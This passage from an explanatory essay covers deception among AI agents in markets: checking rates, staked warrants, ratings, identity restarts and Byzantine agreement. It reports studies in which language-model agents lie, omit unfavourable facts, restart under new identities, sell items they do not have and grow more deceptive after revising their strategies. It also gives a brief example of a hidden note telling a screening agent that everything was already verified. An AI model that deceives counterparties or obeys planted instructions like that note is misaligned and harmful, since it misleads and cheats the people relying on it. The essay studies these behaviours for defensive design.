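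Some agents keep quiet because their developers trained them to. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training agents to protect the people they act for by withholding private information without lying. A judge and human reviewers checked 500 replies from each model for false or misleading statements, and found no sign that the agents had misrepresented information instead of disclosing it. A receiver should treat such an agent's silence as bad news if the agent withholds only what would hurt its owner. If it kept everything confidential, good or bad, its silence would protect dishonest sellers just as missing records do.

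### How often to check

When the seller won't show its records, or the buyer doesn't trust them, the buyer can pay for its own check. Checking every claim is expensive, but checking some at random may be enough.

Let g be what a sender gains from a lie that nobody catches, and P the penalty it pays if the receiver catches it. If the receiver checks with probability q and a check always exposes a lie, the lie is worth on average

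(1 − q)g − qP

This is negative when q is greater than g/(g + P), so checking more often than that makes honesty the better choice.

| Gain from the lie | Penalty if caught | Share of claims to check |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | none | all |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | more than 50% |
| $20,000 | $80,000 | more than 20% |
| $20,000 | $380,000 | more than 5% |
| $1,000,000 | $80,000 | more than 93% |

Real checks miss some lies. If a check exposes only half of all lies, the receiver has to check 40 per cent of claims instead of 20 per cent. If it exposes fewer than 20 per cent of lies, even checking every claim would not deter a sender with $20,000 to gain and $80,000 to lose.

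The receiver must also keep checking after the lies have stopped. Suppose a check costs the retailer $500 and believing a false claim costs it $25,000. If nobody ever lied, the retailer would save money by not checking, and lying would then become profitable again. If the retailer can't commit to a checking rate, the two sides end up in an equilibrium where 2 per cent of claims are false. At that rate, accepting a claim unchecked loses the retailer $500 on average, which is as much as a check costs, so it is only just willing to check. Its total cost is then $500 a claim, the same as if it checked every one. If it could bind itself to check slightly more than 20 per cent of claims, it would deter the lies for about $100 a claim. A firm could do this by setting the checking rate in software that its agent can't override.

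The rule fails when the penalty doesn't matter to the adversary. An adversary that wants the deal to collapse may be willing to pay it. If an outsider has taken over an honest firm's agent, the firm pays the penalty and the outsider loses nothing. An agent that can discard its identity and return under another may never pay. Under the formula, a P of zero means the receiver must check every claim. If the adversary gains even when caught, no rate of checking will deter it.

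Random checks can still catch such an adversary. If the receiver checks 20 per cent of claims, each lie has an 80 per cent chance of getting through, but the chance that ten lies in a row all get through is only 11 per cent. Random checks help little if the first lie does all the damage. Against a saboteur, a receiver does better to check the claims that would do the most harm if they were false.

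A high penalty also falls on honest agents that make mistakes. If an honest agent is wrong about 5 per cent of its claims, and the receiver checks a fifth of all claims and charges $80,000 for each false one it finds, the agent pays an average of $800 per claim. Raising the penalty reduces the number of checks needed, but it may also drive honest firms away.

### Spot checks on a trader's reasons

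Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested random checks with two GPT-4.1 agents. A Trader proposed financial trades, and a Risk Manager approved or rejected them. The Trader could attach a short explanation and up to four claims in a fixed format, covering its intent (reducing risk or speculating), its confidence, and whether the trade stayed within limits on risk and on exposure to price changes. The Risk Manager checked claims against the true figures with a set probability. Bańka and Chudziak use "explanatory equilibrium" to mean a state in which agents keep giving reasons that others can partly check, without having to check everything.

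About half of the trades were close to the limits but within them. The Risk Manager approved more than 96 per cent of these when they came with claims. Without claims, it approved 9 per cent when it never made checks and none when it always did. These rejections were all mistakes, and they illustrate how extreme scepticism can lead a receiver to reject acceptable trades when the sender has no way to show its evidence. The gap was so large partly because the Risk Manager's rules required it to reject borderline trades that came without claims.

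The evidence that checks deterred lying is weaker. Bańka and Chudziak kept the checking rate at 30 per cent and varied the Trader's reward for an approved trade (g) and its penalty for a detected breach (P). If false and true explanations take the same effort to write, the checking rate needed to deter lying is g/(g + P). The table compares this required rate with what happened.

| Gain and penalty | Checking rate needed | Actual rate | Checks that failed | Approved trades that broke a limit |
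|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 33% | 30% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 30% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 and 4 | 20% | 30% | 17% | 0.0% |

In the middle row, checks were far too rare to make lying unprofitable, yet almost no bad trades got through. Bańka and Chudziak attribute this to the threat of checks, but a Trader that calculated its interests would still have lied. GPT-4.1 may not have tried very hard to cheat.

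Their comparison of thorough and light checks supports the same conclusion. Checks of all four claims failed 26 per cent of the time, while checks of one claim chosen at random never failed. If the Trader had behaved the same way under both, the light checks should have failed at least a quarter as often, or about 6.5 per cent of the time. Alternatively, the faults may have appeared only when the Risk Manager compared one claim with another. But bad approvals were about as rare with light checks (0.6 per cent) as with thorough ones (1.0 per cent), and they stayed below 1 per cent in the main experiment even when the Risk Manager checked nothing, so something other than detection was probably keeping them low. The fixed format may have helped, but we can't tell how much because the experiment had no condition in which the Trader explained itself only in ordinary text.

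### Mistakes, lies and trust

A failed check proves that a claim was false, but not that the sender knew it was. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that separates knowing deception from error. Eighteen models acted as customer-service agents in 112 cases about matters such as refunds, security deposits and insurance claims. In 64 of the cases, the written rules entitled the customer to what they asked for. Before each conversation, the model answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. The researchers scored it for deception only if it had answered correctly, so a later denial was unlikely to be an honest mistake.

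The company's instructions gave the agent a reason to refuse but never told it to lie. Some models rarely made false claims under this pressure, while others made them in several kinds of case. Most models made false claims more often when explicitly ordered to deny the customer's entitlement. In five of the eight kinds of case, the most common way to mislead the customer was to misstate the company's policy, even though the customer, played by another agent, could look it up.

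The researchers designed the customer to check less when it trusted the agent more, to lose most trust when it caught a false claim, and to regain some after honest dealings. Many real customers probably behave this way. A patient adversary can exploit this by telling the truth until the checking rate falls below g/(g + P), and then lying when g is largest.

Bańka and Chudziak suggest, as future work, that receivers could let the checking rate fall towards zero as a sender's reputation improves. This would save money with honest senders, but it would also help an adversary that plans to build trust and then lie near the end. The rule above instead bases the rate on what the sender could gain by lying about the particular claim.

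### Choosing what to claim and what to check

Most negotiations mix claims that the receiver can check with claims that it can't. A buyer can look up a used car's registered owner but not how gently that owner drove. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies such cases with a game called MixTalk. The sender knows 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. Each attribute is scored from 0 to 4, and half are checkable. The sender chooses which attributes to make claims about, pays a small cost for each claim, and adds a short statement in its own words.

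The receiver then estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out. It can make two to four checks in the smaller game and three to eight in the larger one, but some checks are unreliable. The receiver's score is its accuracy minus a penalty for each check. The sender wants the receiver to be accurate about some attributes and to overestimate others.

If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its whole reward for that round, including what it could have earned honestly. A sender that could get 0.5 honestly and 0.6 with a successful lie should tell the truth if its chance of getting caught is above one in six. Receivers had enough checks to cover about half of the checkable attributes, so lying was often risky, though unreliable checks reduced the risk.

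Five models played both roles against each other and against copies of themselves. The table gives results for the smaller game. The columns for omissions and false claims weight each attribute by its importance to the sender.

| Model | Score as sender | Score as receiver | Omissions | False claims, checkable | False claims, uncheckable | Spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
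| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers, but they tested only five models, and the pattern is weak when GPT-4.1 mini, which was poor in both roles, is included. Kimi was the best sender and a weak receiver, and Gemini was the reverse.

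The pattern is also weak evidence about which receivers are easy to fool. All five were almost equally accurate, at 0.83 to 0.86, and each one's score was almost exactly its accuracy minus its spending on checks. Kimi did badly as a receiver because it paid for too many checks, and GPT-4.1 mini spent more on checks than its estimates were worth.

Lying helped the senders little. GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims and scored 0.47, compared with 0.53 for Kimi, which lied often. In the larger game, Kimi lied at the same rate, but receivers caught its lies more often and Grok overtook Kimi.

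Since overspending was the main weakness, Mahmud and colleagues capped the Grok receiver's spending and gave it a summary of how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim. In the larger game, this cut its checking costs by 18.7 per cent and raised its score by 6.5 per cent, without making it less accurate. The senders had no chance to adapt, because the improved receiver faced their original messages. A sender that learned which kinds of claims the receiver usually skipped could lie in those claims.

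### From false claims to omissions

Mahmud and colleagues also varied how much the receiver could check, using Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. In one version, the receiver could check nothing and claims were free. In another, it automatically saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned.

| What the receiver could check | What the sender mostly did | Receiver's accuracy |
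|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Made many more false claims, about all kinds of attributes | Lowest |
| Some claims, at a cost | Mixed true claims, false claims and omissions | In between |
| Everything the sender mentioned | Left out unfavourable attributes and rarely lied | Highest |

So checks made the receiver better informed, but the sender switched from lies to omissions in response. One pair of models is thin evidence, though the direction fits the theory. Omissions might survive even in the last version, where the receiver knew that the sender had all the information and unravelling might seem to predict that they would disappear. One possible reason is that the sender normally has to give something up to make a claim in this game, so it has an innocent reason to leave things out.

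Another possible reason is that receivers weren't sceptical enough. In the larger game, senders left out attributes that carried between 50 and 77 per cent of the total weight. The receivers played by Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini estimated the missing attributes at almost exactly the average they would have assumed before reading the message. Much like the people in Jin and colleagues' experiment, they inferred little from the omissions. An agent can mislead such receivers without saying anything that a check could contradict. Receivers can counter this by asking directly about whatever is missing and treating a refusal to answer as evidence about it.

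The game left out attacks that manipulate the receiver outside the game, such as planting instructions in a message. Mahmud and colleagues' instructions steered senders away from these and towards relevant messages. A real adversary might hide a note in its application telling the screening agent that another department had already verified everything. If the agent obeyed the note, its budget for checks would not protect it. The results therefore describe senders that lie but follow the game's rules, and a receiver that reads messages from strangers needs separate protection against other attacks.

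### Reports that nobody can check

The receiver has no way to check some claims. *Truthful AI Advisors* tested what models say in that situation, using Crawford and Sobel's game. In theory, a biased sender in this game should name only a broad range. Eight models each learned the true value θ and their own bias b, then sent a message.

The models instead reported θ + b, the value they wanted the receiver to choose. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of their numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference. If the heater firms' agents behaved this way, a sales agent that knew the best order was 5,000 would give the false figure of 6,000, but a retailer that knew the bias would subtract 1,000 and get the exact answer.

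Crawford and Sobel's theory rules this out as an equilibrium, and some of the models could apparently have played the strategy it predicts. When the researchers told them how many ranges to use, the four reasoning models named a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the textbook formula instead of working it out. Gemini 3.5 Flash probably did more than follow the hint, since it sometimes gave the correct ranges even when the researchers told it the wrong number.

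These results do not prove that the models prefer honesty. The simulated receiver had learned how each sender's messages related to the truth, so a vague message would have hurt the sender more than an open exaggeration. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test a case in which vagueness benefits the sender. False claims rose sharply in MixTalk's version without checks, where the sender had instructions to be persuasive and gained when the receiver overestimated certain attributes.

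The receiver also has to know the bias to subtract it. If a seller recommends 6,000 heaters, the receiver should order 5,000 if the seller's bias is 0.1 and 6,000 if the seller has no bias. A hidden adversary looks like the unbiased seller, so the receiver subtracts nothing and orders 1,000 heaters too many.

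## Sellers who stake money on their claims

A biased seller can write the same recommendation as an unbiased one, so the retailer's agent can learn more by asking the seller to back its claim with money. Suppose the manufacturer deposits $100,000 with a third party, and the retailer receives the deposit if it can show that the heater sold badly in other shops. A manufacturer with good sales figures expects to get its money back, so it has less reason to refuse than one with bad figures.

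The deposit is a costly signal, of the kind Michael Spence analysed in his 1973 work on education and jobs. A costly signal is informative only if it costs an honest sender less than being believed is worth, and a liar more. Economists call the general version of this requirement the single-crossing condition. Suppose being believed is worth $50,000 to the manufacturer, whether or not the heater sells well. Honest and dishonest manufacturers would both profit from a $20,000 advertising campaign, so the retailer would learn nothing from it. Neither would buy a $60,000 campaign.

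A deposit can meet this condition because only a liar should lose the money. If the retailer has an 80 per cent chance of disproving a false claim, the deposit costs a liar $80,000 on average, while an honest manufacturer gives up only what the money would have earned elsewhere. The deposit therefore wastes much less than the course that used up most of Sally's gain.

### Ratings as a delayed penalty

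Most online markets rely on ratings instead, so a dishonest seller loses later sales. Suppose a seller earns $4 by selling a good item honestly and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. If one bad rating drives all buyers away, a lie gains $2 now and loses $4 on every later sale. The seller therefore earns more by being honest as long as it expects to make more than half a sale, on average, in the future. On its last sale, it earns $2 more by lying because there are no later sales to lose.

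If everyone knows which sale is the last, the incentive to cheat in that sale extends to all the earlier ones. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) explains this for a market that lasts 16 rounds. Buyers expect fraud in round 16 whatever happened before, so a seller gains nothing from a good record in round 15. Sellers therefore cheat in round 15 too, which makes a good record in round 14 worthless, and so on back to the first round.

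Erlei and Meub also ran such a market with GPT-5.1 agents. Some played experts who knew whether a customer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment, and others played the customers. Letting customers recognise experts they had dealt with before had only small effects on fraud, in no consistent direction. A liability rule that required experts to solve the customer's problem worked better. Every customer took part under this rule, even when the market lasted a single round. But the software enforced the rule, so the experts could not break it.

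Slow ratings also weaken the penalty. If buyers see a rating three rounds after the sale instead of one, the seller in the example can lie three times before it loses any business, and gains $6 instead of $2.

A seller that can start again under a new name may lose hardly anything. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest operator secretly ran up to nine of the twelve sellers. Whenever an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the operator replaced that identity with a new one that started at 0.8. With three identities, the operator took less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue, and with nine it took 10 to 17 per cent, depending on which model played the buyers. Buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud, but they also bought less, and bids fell from about ten per step to six.

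Identities can also rate each other. *AgentValve* (2026) puts the median cost of pushing an AI agent's score past a trust threshold at between 0.27 and 5.5 cents on the blockchains it covers. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing ratings on who has paid whom, starting from sellers that the buyer already trusts. In its simulations with 813 buyers, manipulating these ratings cost an attacker 20 per cent of the buyers' total spending. A good rating is therefore expensive to fake, but a seller that earned its rating honestly can still cheat on its last sale.

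A good reputation can make cheating more tempting, because customers trust the agent with more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as capital that an agent can either keep earning from or cash in by cheating. Suppose an agent handles $10,000 of customers' money each month, earns a 5 per cent fee and could steal half. Stealing would bring in $5,000 at once, compared with a fee of $500. Whether the agent steals depends on how much future income it would lose, and it would lose less if it could start again under a cheap new identity.

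Language models seem to recognise these weaknesses. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) interviewed GPT-4o sellers in every round of TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market they built. All the sellers said they would sell poor goods in a final round. When told to imagine that fraud had earned them many bad reviews, 63 per cent said they would restart under a new identity. Only 16 per cent said they would use a delay in ratings to cheat. The questions were hypothetical and had two fixed answers, but sellers also restarted about 11 times per run in the market itself.

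### What wins when lying is free

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied competition with no penalty for lying, not even a delayed one. Pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities, costs and timelines. The client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner based only on the bidders' statements. After one session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy. The table shows the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

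| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Turns with deception before | Turns with deception after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

All six models won more and deceived more after a single revision. The extra deception probably explains only part of their success, because before the revision they made false claims in at least 84 per cent of sessions and still won very little. They may have learned to write better bids.

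Agents told to be honest when revising their strategies could also win, and Gemini won every contract this way. But the honesty-guided versions of Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four under neutral revision. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as extra rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so it is doubtful that these agents won by being honest.

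Deceptive strategies also worked better in nine unfamiliar scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every contract with strategies guided towards deception, while Qwen won 67 per cent with one guided towards honesty. This may be because a liar can claim whatever the client asks for, whereas an honest bidder has to find real strengths that fit. A firm that keeps whichever version of its agent wins the most contracts could end up with a dishonest one without asking for it.

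### How a staked warrant works

Lei and colleagues' market lets a seller add a penalty to its own claim. In each round:

1. The seller decides whether to make good or poor items, how to advertise them and whether to attach a warrant. A warrant on a claim of good quality puts $8 in escrow, meaning that the platform holds the money until the claim has stood or fallen.
2. The buyer sees the advertised quality, the price, the seller's ratings and any warrant. It discovers the true quality only after paying.
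3. The buyer can then challenge a warranted claim for a $1 fee.
4. If the claim was false, the seller forfeits the $8 to the buyer. If it was true, the seller keeps its deposit and the buyer loses the fee.

The platform fixes the prices. A good item costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
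|---|---|---|
| Good item, sold as good | $4 | $4 |
| Poor item, sold as poor | $1 | $1 |
| Poor item, sold as good, no challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Poor item, sold as good with a warrant, successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

Let E be the deposit and c the probability that the buyer challenges a false claim. The seller keeps the price even when it is caught, so a warranted lie earns on average

price of a good item − cost of a poor item − cE

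Lying is worse for the seller than honestly selling a good item if cE exceeds the cost saved by making a poor one. It is worse than honestly selling a poor item if cE exceeds the extra price gained by calling it good. Here the saving is $2 and the extra price is $5, so c must be above 1/4 to meet the first condition and above 5/8 to meet the second.

Suppose buyers challenge half of all false claims. A lie then earns 6 − 0.5 × 8 = $2 on average. A seller that can make good items earns more by selling them honestly for a profit of $4, but one with only poor items in stock still earns more by lying, because honesty would earn it only $1 per item. If buyers challenge three-quarters of false claims, a lie earns nothing on average, and both sellers earn more by being honest.

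Lei and colleagues give only 1/4 as the threshold for c, which is too low even for some sellers that can make good items. Each seller has $18 a round to spend on production, and two poor items cost as much to make as one good one. If the deposit doesn't come out of the same budget, the seller can either lie about two poor items, which is worth 2(6 − 8c) dollars, or make one honest sale worth $4. The honest sale earns more only if c is above 1/2.

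A challenge costs the buyer $1 and pays $8 if the claim was false, so it is worth making when the buyer thinks the chance of a false claim is more than one in eight. In this market the buyer has seen the item and knows whether the claim was false, so a justified challenge earns it $7. This avoids a problem with random checks, which receivers stop paying for once lies become rare.

The warrant also avoids the main weaknesses of ratings. A seller that makes a false claim loses its deposit in the same round, so it has as much reason to be honest in the last round as in the first, and it can't recover the money by changing its name.

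But a liar can leave the warrant off. The system works fully only if buyers refuse to pay the high price for an item without one. Honest sellers then have good reason to attach warrants, and a missing warrant becomes as suspicious as a seller's silence about its sales records.

### GPT-4o sellers with and without warrants

Lei and colleagues ran the market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o, for ten rounds. They repeated each condition five times. In three more pairs of conditions, they put sellers under financial pressure by posting messages in a chat channel about higher platform fees, competitors' price cuts or a loan payment due in seven days. The table gives averages per run.

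| Condition | False sales, ratings only | False sales, with warrants | Buyers' gain, ratings only | Buyers' gain, with warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 45.8 | 14.0 | $776 | $1,485 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Loan payment | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Without pressure, warrants cut false sales from 13 to 3 per cent of all sales. Sellers also made more good items, and their total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625. Warrants did little to reduce lying in the price war, where the difference of 1.8 false sales was much smaller than the variation between runs.

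Surprisingly, sellers lied much less under pressure than without it. But they could talk to each other only in the pressure runs, so the chat may explain the difference. A run with the chat but no alarming messages would have helped separate the effect of the chat from that of the pressure.

The comparison is also unfair to ratings, because buyers had so much money that they bought every item on offer and a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. A seller that cared only about profit would have made nine poor items a round and advertised them all as good. Ten such sellers would have offered 90 falsely advertised items a round, and the buyers could have afforded 70 of them, or 700 per run. GPT-4o was far less dishonest than this, even without warrants, so the experiment was a weak test of whether warrants can restrain a determined liar.

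The reported profits also don't show any seller losing a deposit. Without pressure, the average run with warrants had 364.6 honest sales of good items, 83 honest sales of poor ones and 14 false sales. At $4, $1 and $6 each, these add up to $1,625.40, the total profit that Lei and colleagues report. The buyers' gains also add up without any compensation. Either the liars left off the warrants, or nobody challenged them, or the accounts omit forfeits. Sellers could have lied without a warrant and still sold everything, yet they rarely lied. Perhaps reading about penalties in their instructions made them more honest.

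Five runs of one model from 2024 are weak evidence. In the ratings-only market where Lei and colleagues interviewed them, sellers falsely advertised 131.6 items per run, almost three times as many as in the ratings-only runs in the table. That difference is larger than the apparent effect of the warrants.

### Human buyers

An earlier experiment used similar warrants with 250 people as buyers. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports that staked claims limited deceptive strategies. Mehta also co-led the TruthMarketTwin study, so that study is not an independent test of the earlier one.

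A longer draft, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes the design. Each participant played up to seven rounds against seven automated sellers, which could change their brand name and erase their ratings at no cost. Half of the participants saw only ratings, and the other half could also buy warranted items. Warranted items sold better and made their first sale about three rounds sooner, so a deposit helped sellers with no track record.

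Human buyers did worse with warrants, unlike the GPT-4o buyers. Warranted items cost 20 per cent more and people had no extra money to spend, so they bought less. Some also challenged true claims, apparently hoping to win the deposit, and lost their fees.

The experiment's evidence about sellers is less clear. Lei and colleagues say that language models played the sellers, but their draft describes bots with fixed patterns, such as one that always cheats and one that is honest until the last round. Bots like these can't be deterred because they follow a script. Lei and colleagues do report that false claims fell, but they note that the result still "needs statistical testing".

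### Selling things that do not exist

A seller with no item to deliver saves the whole cost of making one. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied such sellers in a simulated second-hand market with ratings but no deposits. They ran three markets of 100 agents each for 30 simulated days, then had each of five models control 20 agents in each market for another week. The ordinary instructions were to list only items the agent owned and to describe them truthfully. The adversarial instructions were to get money out of other agents, for instance by listing items the agent did not have.

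The table shows how many of the tested sellers' agreed deals were confirmed as complete by both sides even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
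| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Average weekly earnings rose from $20 per agent to $33 under adversarial instructions, mostly from items the sellers had never held. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results assuming that any buyer who inspected an item before confirming would notice a problem and refuse it. Earnings were then nearly the same under ordinary instructions ($17.65) and adversarial ones ($18.18). Cheating was profitable mainly because buyers confirmed deals without acting on what an inspection should have shown them.

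An $8 deposit would not stop this kind of fraud in Lei and colleagues' market. If c is the share of buyers who challenge, a seller that charges $8 and delivers nothing earns an average of 8 − 8c dollars per sale, which is more than zero unless every buyer challenges. To deter a seller that has nothing else to sell, the deposit must be greater than the price divided by c. If four in five buyers challenge, the deposit on an $8 sale must be more than $10.

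Deposits, like the penalties for failed checks, would penalize careless agents as well as dishonest ones. Even with ordinary instructions, all five models promised the same item to more than one buyer. Some of these sellers may have lost track of their stock, the way agents in the resource game lost track of their plans.

### Who decides, and who can afford to lose

Someone has to judge after the sale whether the seller's claim was true. TruthMarketTwin's software has access to the true quality of every item, and the experiment with human buyers used a judge that was always right instead of the jury of users its designers had planned. Real judges make mistakes, and if they wrongly uphold more than one in eight challenges to true claims, a buyer can profit from challenging an honest seller, because the chance of winning $8 is worth more than the $1 fee. At an error rate of one in five, such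 a challenge on average earns the buyer 60 cents and costs the seller $1.60 of its $4 profit.

An auditor could check the manufacturer's claim about past sales against shops' records, and by October everyone will know whether it kept a production line free in September. Other claims may never be settled. In Erlei and Meub's study, a customer can tell whether an expert's treatment worked, but not whether a cheaper one would have worked too. A seller's claim about the lowest price it would accept is just as hard to disprove.

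A larger stake can deter a liar with more to gain, but honest agents have to tie up the money as well. In the example based on Gatta and colleagues' model, the agent could steal half of the $10,000 it handled. If it expects to lose its stake whenever it steals, and could earn 2 per cent a month by investing that money elsewhere, the stake has to be about $4,600 before a month of honest work earns it more than stealing. Tying up that much costs an honest agent $92 a month, nearly a fifth of its $500 fee. An honest small firm may not have the money to stake.

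A deposit, like the penalty for a failed check, may not deter a saboteur or an outsider who has taken over an honest firm's agent. But the victim does receive the forfeited deposit. In Lei and colleagues' market, a saboteur that sells a poor item under a warrant loses $2, while a buyer that challenges it still gains $3 instead of $4. The retailer in the heater example would receive $100,000, which might cover the unsold stock. If the false claim also cost the retailer a winter's trade worth $500,000, it would bear the other $400,000.

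## Group agreement with hidden saboteurs

When several agents have to act together, honest members can protect themselves without a deposit by outnumbering the liars. But they can't simply count votes, because a liar can equivocate, which means sending different messages to different recipients while claiming that they are the same. Suppose the manufacturer's agent tells a haulier's agent that the heaters will be ready on 1 October, tells a warehouse's agent that they will be ready on 9 October, and assures both that everyone has the same date. The haulier's and warehouse's agents could compare dates, but if the dates differ, each has to consider that the other might be lying.

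The same problem arises in machines that run several processors in parallel to keep working if one fails. A faulty processor may report different values to different processors. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out how many faulty processors a machine can tolerate. Lamport writes in a later note on the paper that people had generally assumed a machine with three processors could tolerate one faulty one. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* as a story about generals, some of them traitors, because Lamport thought a story would attract more attention. Computer scientists now call a group member Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including lying and sabotage.

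### Three generals and one traitor

A commander has to send an order, "attack" or "retreat", to two lieutenants. In the coordinated attack problem, the generals were honest but the messengers were unreliable. Here every message arrives and its recipient knows who sent it, but any one of the three generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. The generals need a procedure which ensures that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

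Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack". Lieutenant 2 then tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

- Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. The commander told both of them to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying about it.
- The commander is the traitor. The commander told Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

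Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages whether the commander is loyal or a traitor, so it must act the same way in both cases. It must attack if the commander is loyal, so it also attacks if the commander is the traitor. But in that second case, Lieutenant 2 has received an order to retreat, and Lieutenant 1 reports an order to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 follows its own order and retreats. The traitor has therefore prevented the two loyal lieutenants from acting together.

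More discussion doesn't help, because the traitor can keep telling each lieutenant a consistent story. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, but Pease and colleagues had already proved the result rigorously, even for generals who exchange messages forever.

Larger groups also can't guarantee agreement if a third or more of their members are traitors. Suppose six generals had a procedure that could cope with two traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing two of the six parts. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the procedure can handle, so the three generals could guarantee agreement despite the traitor, which is impossible. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors. It needs just as many even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

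### How four generals succeed

With a commander and three lieutenants, the following procedure copes with one traitor:

1. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order it received.
3. Each lieutenant now has three reports of the order and obeys the majority. If there is no majority, it retreats.

If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two accurate reports and at most one false one, so it obeys the commander. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard. Say the commander told Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack and Lieutenant 3 to retreat. All three end up with the same list of two attacks and one retreat, so they all attack.

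Lieutenant 1 still can't tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 3 lied, but the procedure produces agreement without identifying the traitor. As a result, the traitor can go unpunished and try again next time.

To cope with more traitors, members also have to relay what they were told about other members' reports, which takes f + 1 rounds for f traitors. The number of messages rises quickly, as the table shows for a single order under the procedure of Lamport and colleagues.

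| Traitors | Members needed | Rounds | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |

Ordinary software can handle this many short messages, but it would be expensive to have a language model read and answer each one.

The bound also assumes that one traitor can't pose as several agents. A group of twelve can tolerate at most three traitors. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, one operator ran as many as nine of the twelve used-car sellers and so could have defeated any procedure of this kind.

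### What signatures change

A traitorous lieutenant causes trouble by misreporting what the commander said. The commander can prevent this by digitally signing every order, provided that nobody can forge the signature and anyone can detect a change to the text. A lieutenant that received a signed "attack" cannot show anyone a signed "retreat". It can only keep quiet, and the other lieutenant then follows the one signed order it has.

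A traitorous commander can still sign two different orders. But when the lieutenants exchange them, both see "attack" and "retreat" with the same signature, so they know the commander is the traitor. Both then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict. With signatures, the haulier and the warehouse could likewise each have shown the retailer two signed dates, proving that the manufacturer's agent had given them different dates.

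With signatures, three generals can cope with one traitor, and Lamport and colleagues give a procedure that works for any number of traitors in a group of any size. Lamport's note on the earlier paper gives a stricter requirement of 2f + 1 members, where f is the number of traitors. The results probably differ because the group's goal differs. Signatures are enough to make all honest members act on the same order from one sender, but if the members then decide by majority vote, honest members must still outnumber traitors.

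A signature shows who sent a message, which makes it easy to expose equivocation (sending conflicting messages to different agents), but it doesn't prevent a commander from signing the same lie and sending it to everyone.

### Splitting, steering and stalling

A procedure for reaching agreement should have three properties. Agreement means that honest members never reach different decisions. Validity means that the decision meets a standard that depends on the task. For the generals, lieutenants must obey a loyal commander. Liveness means that the group eventually decides.

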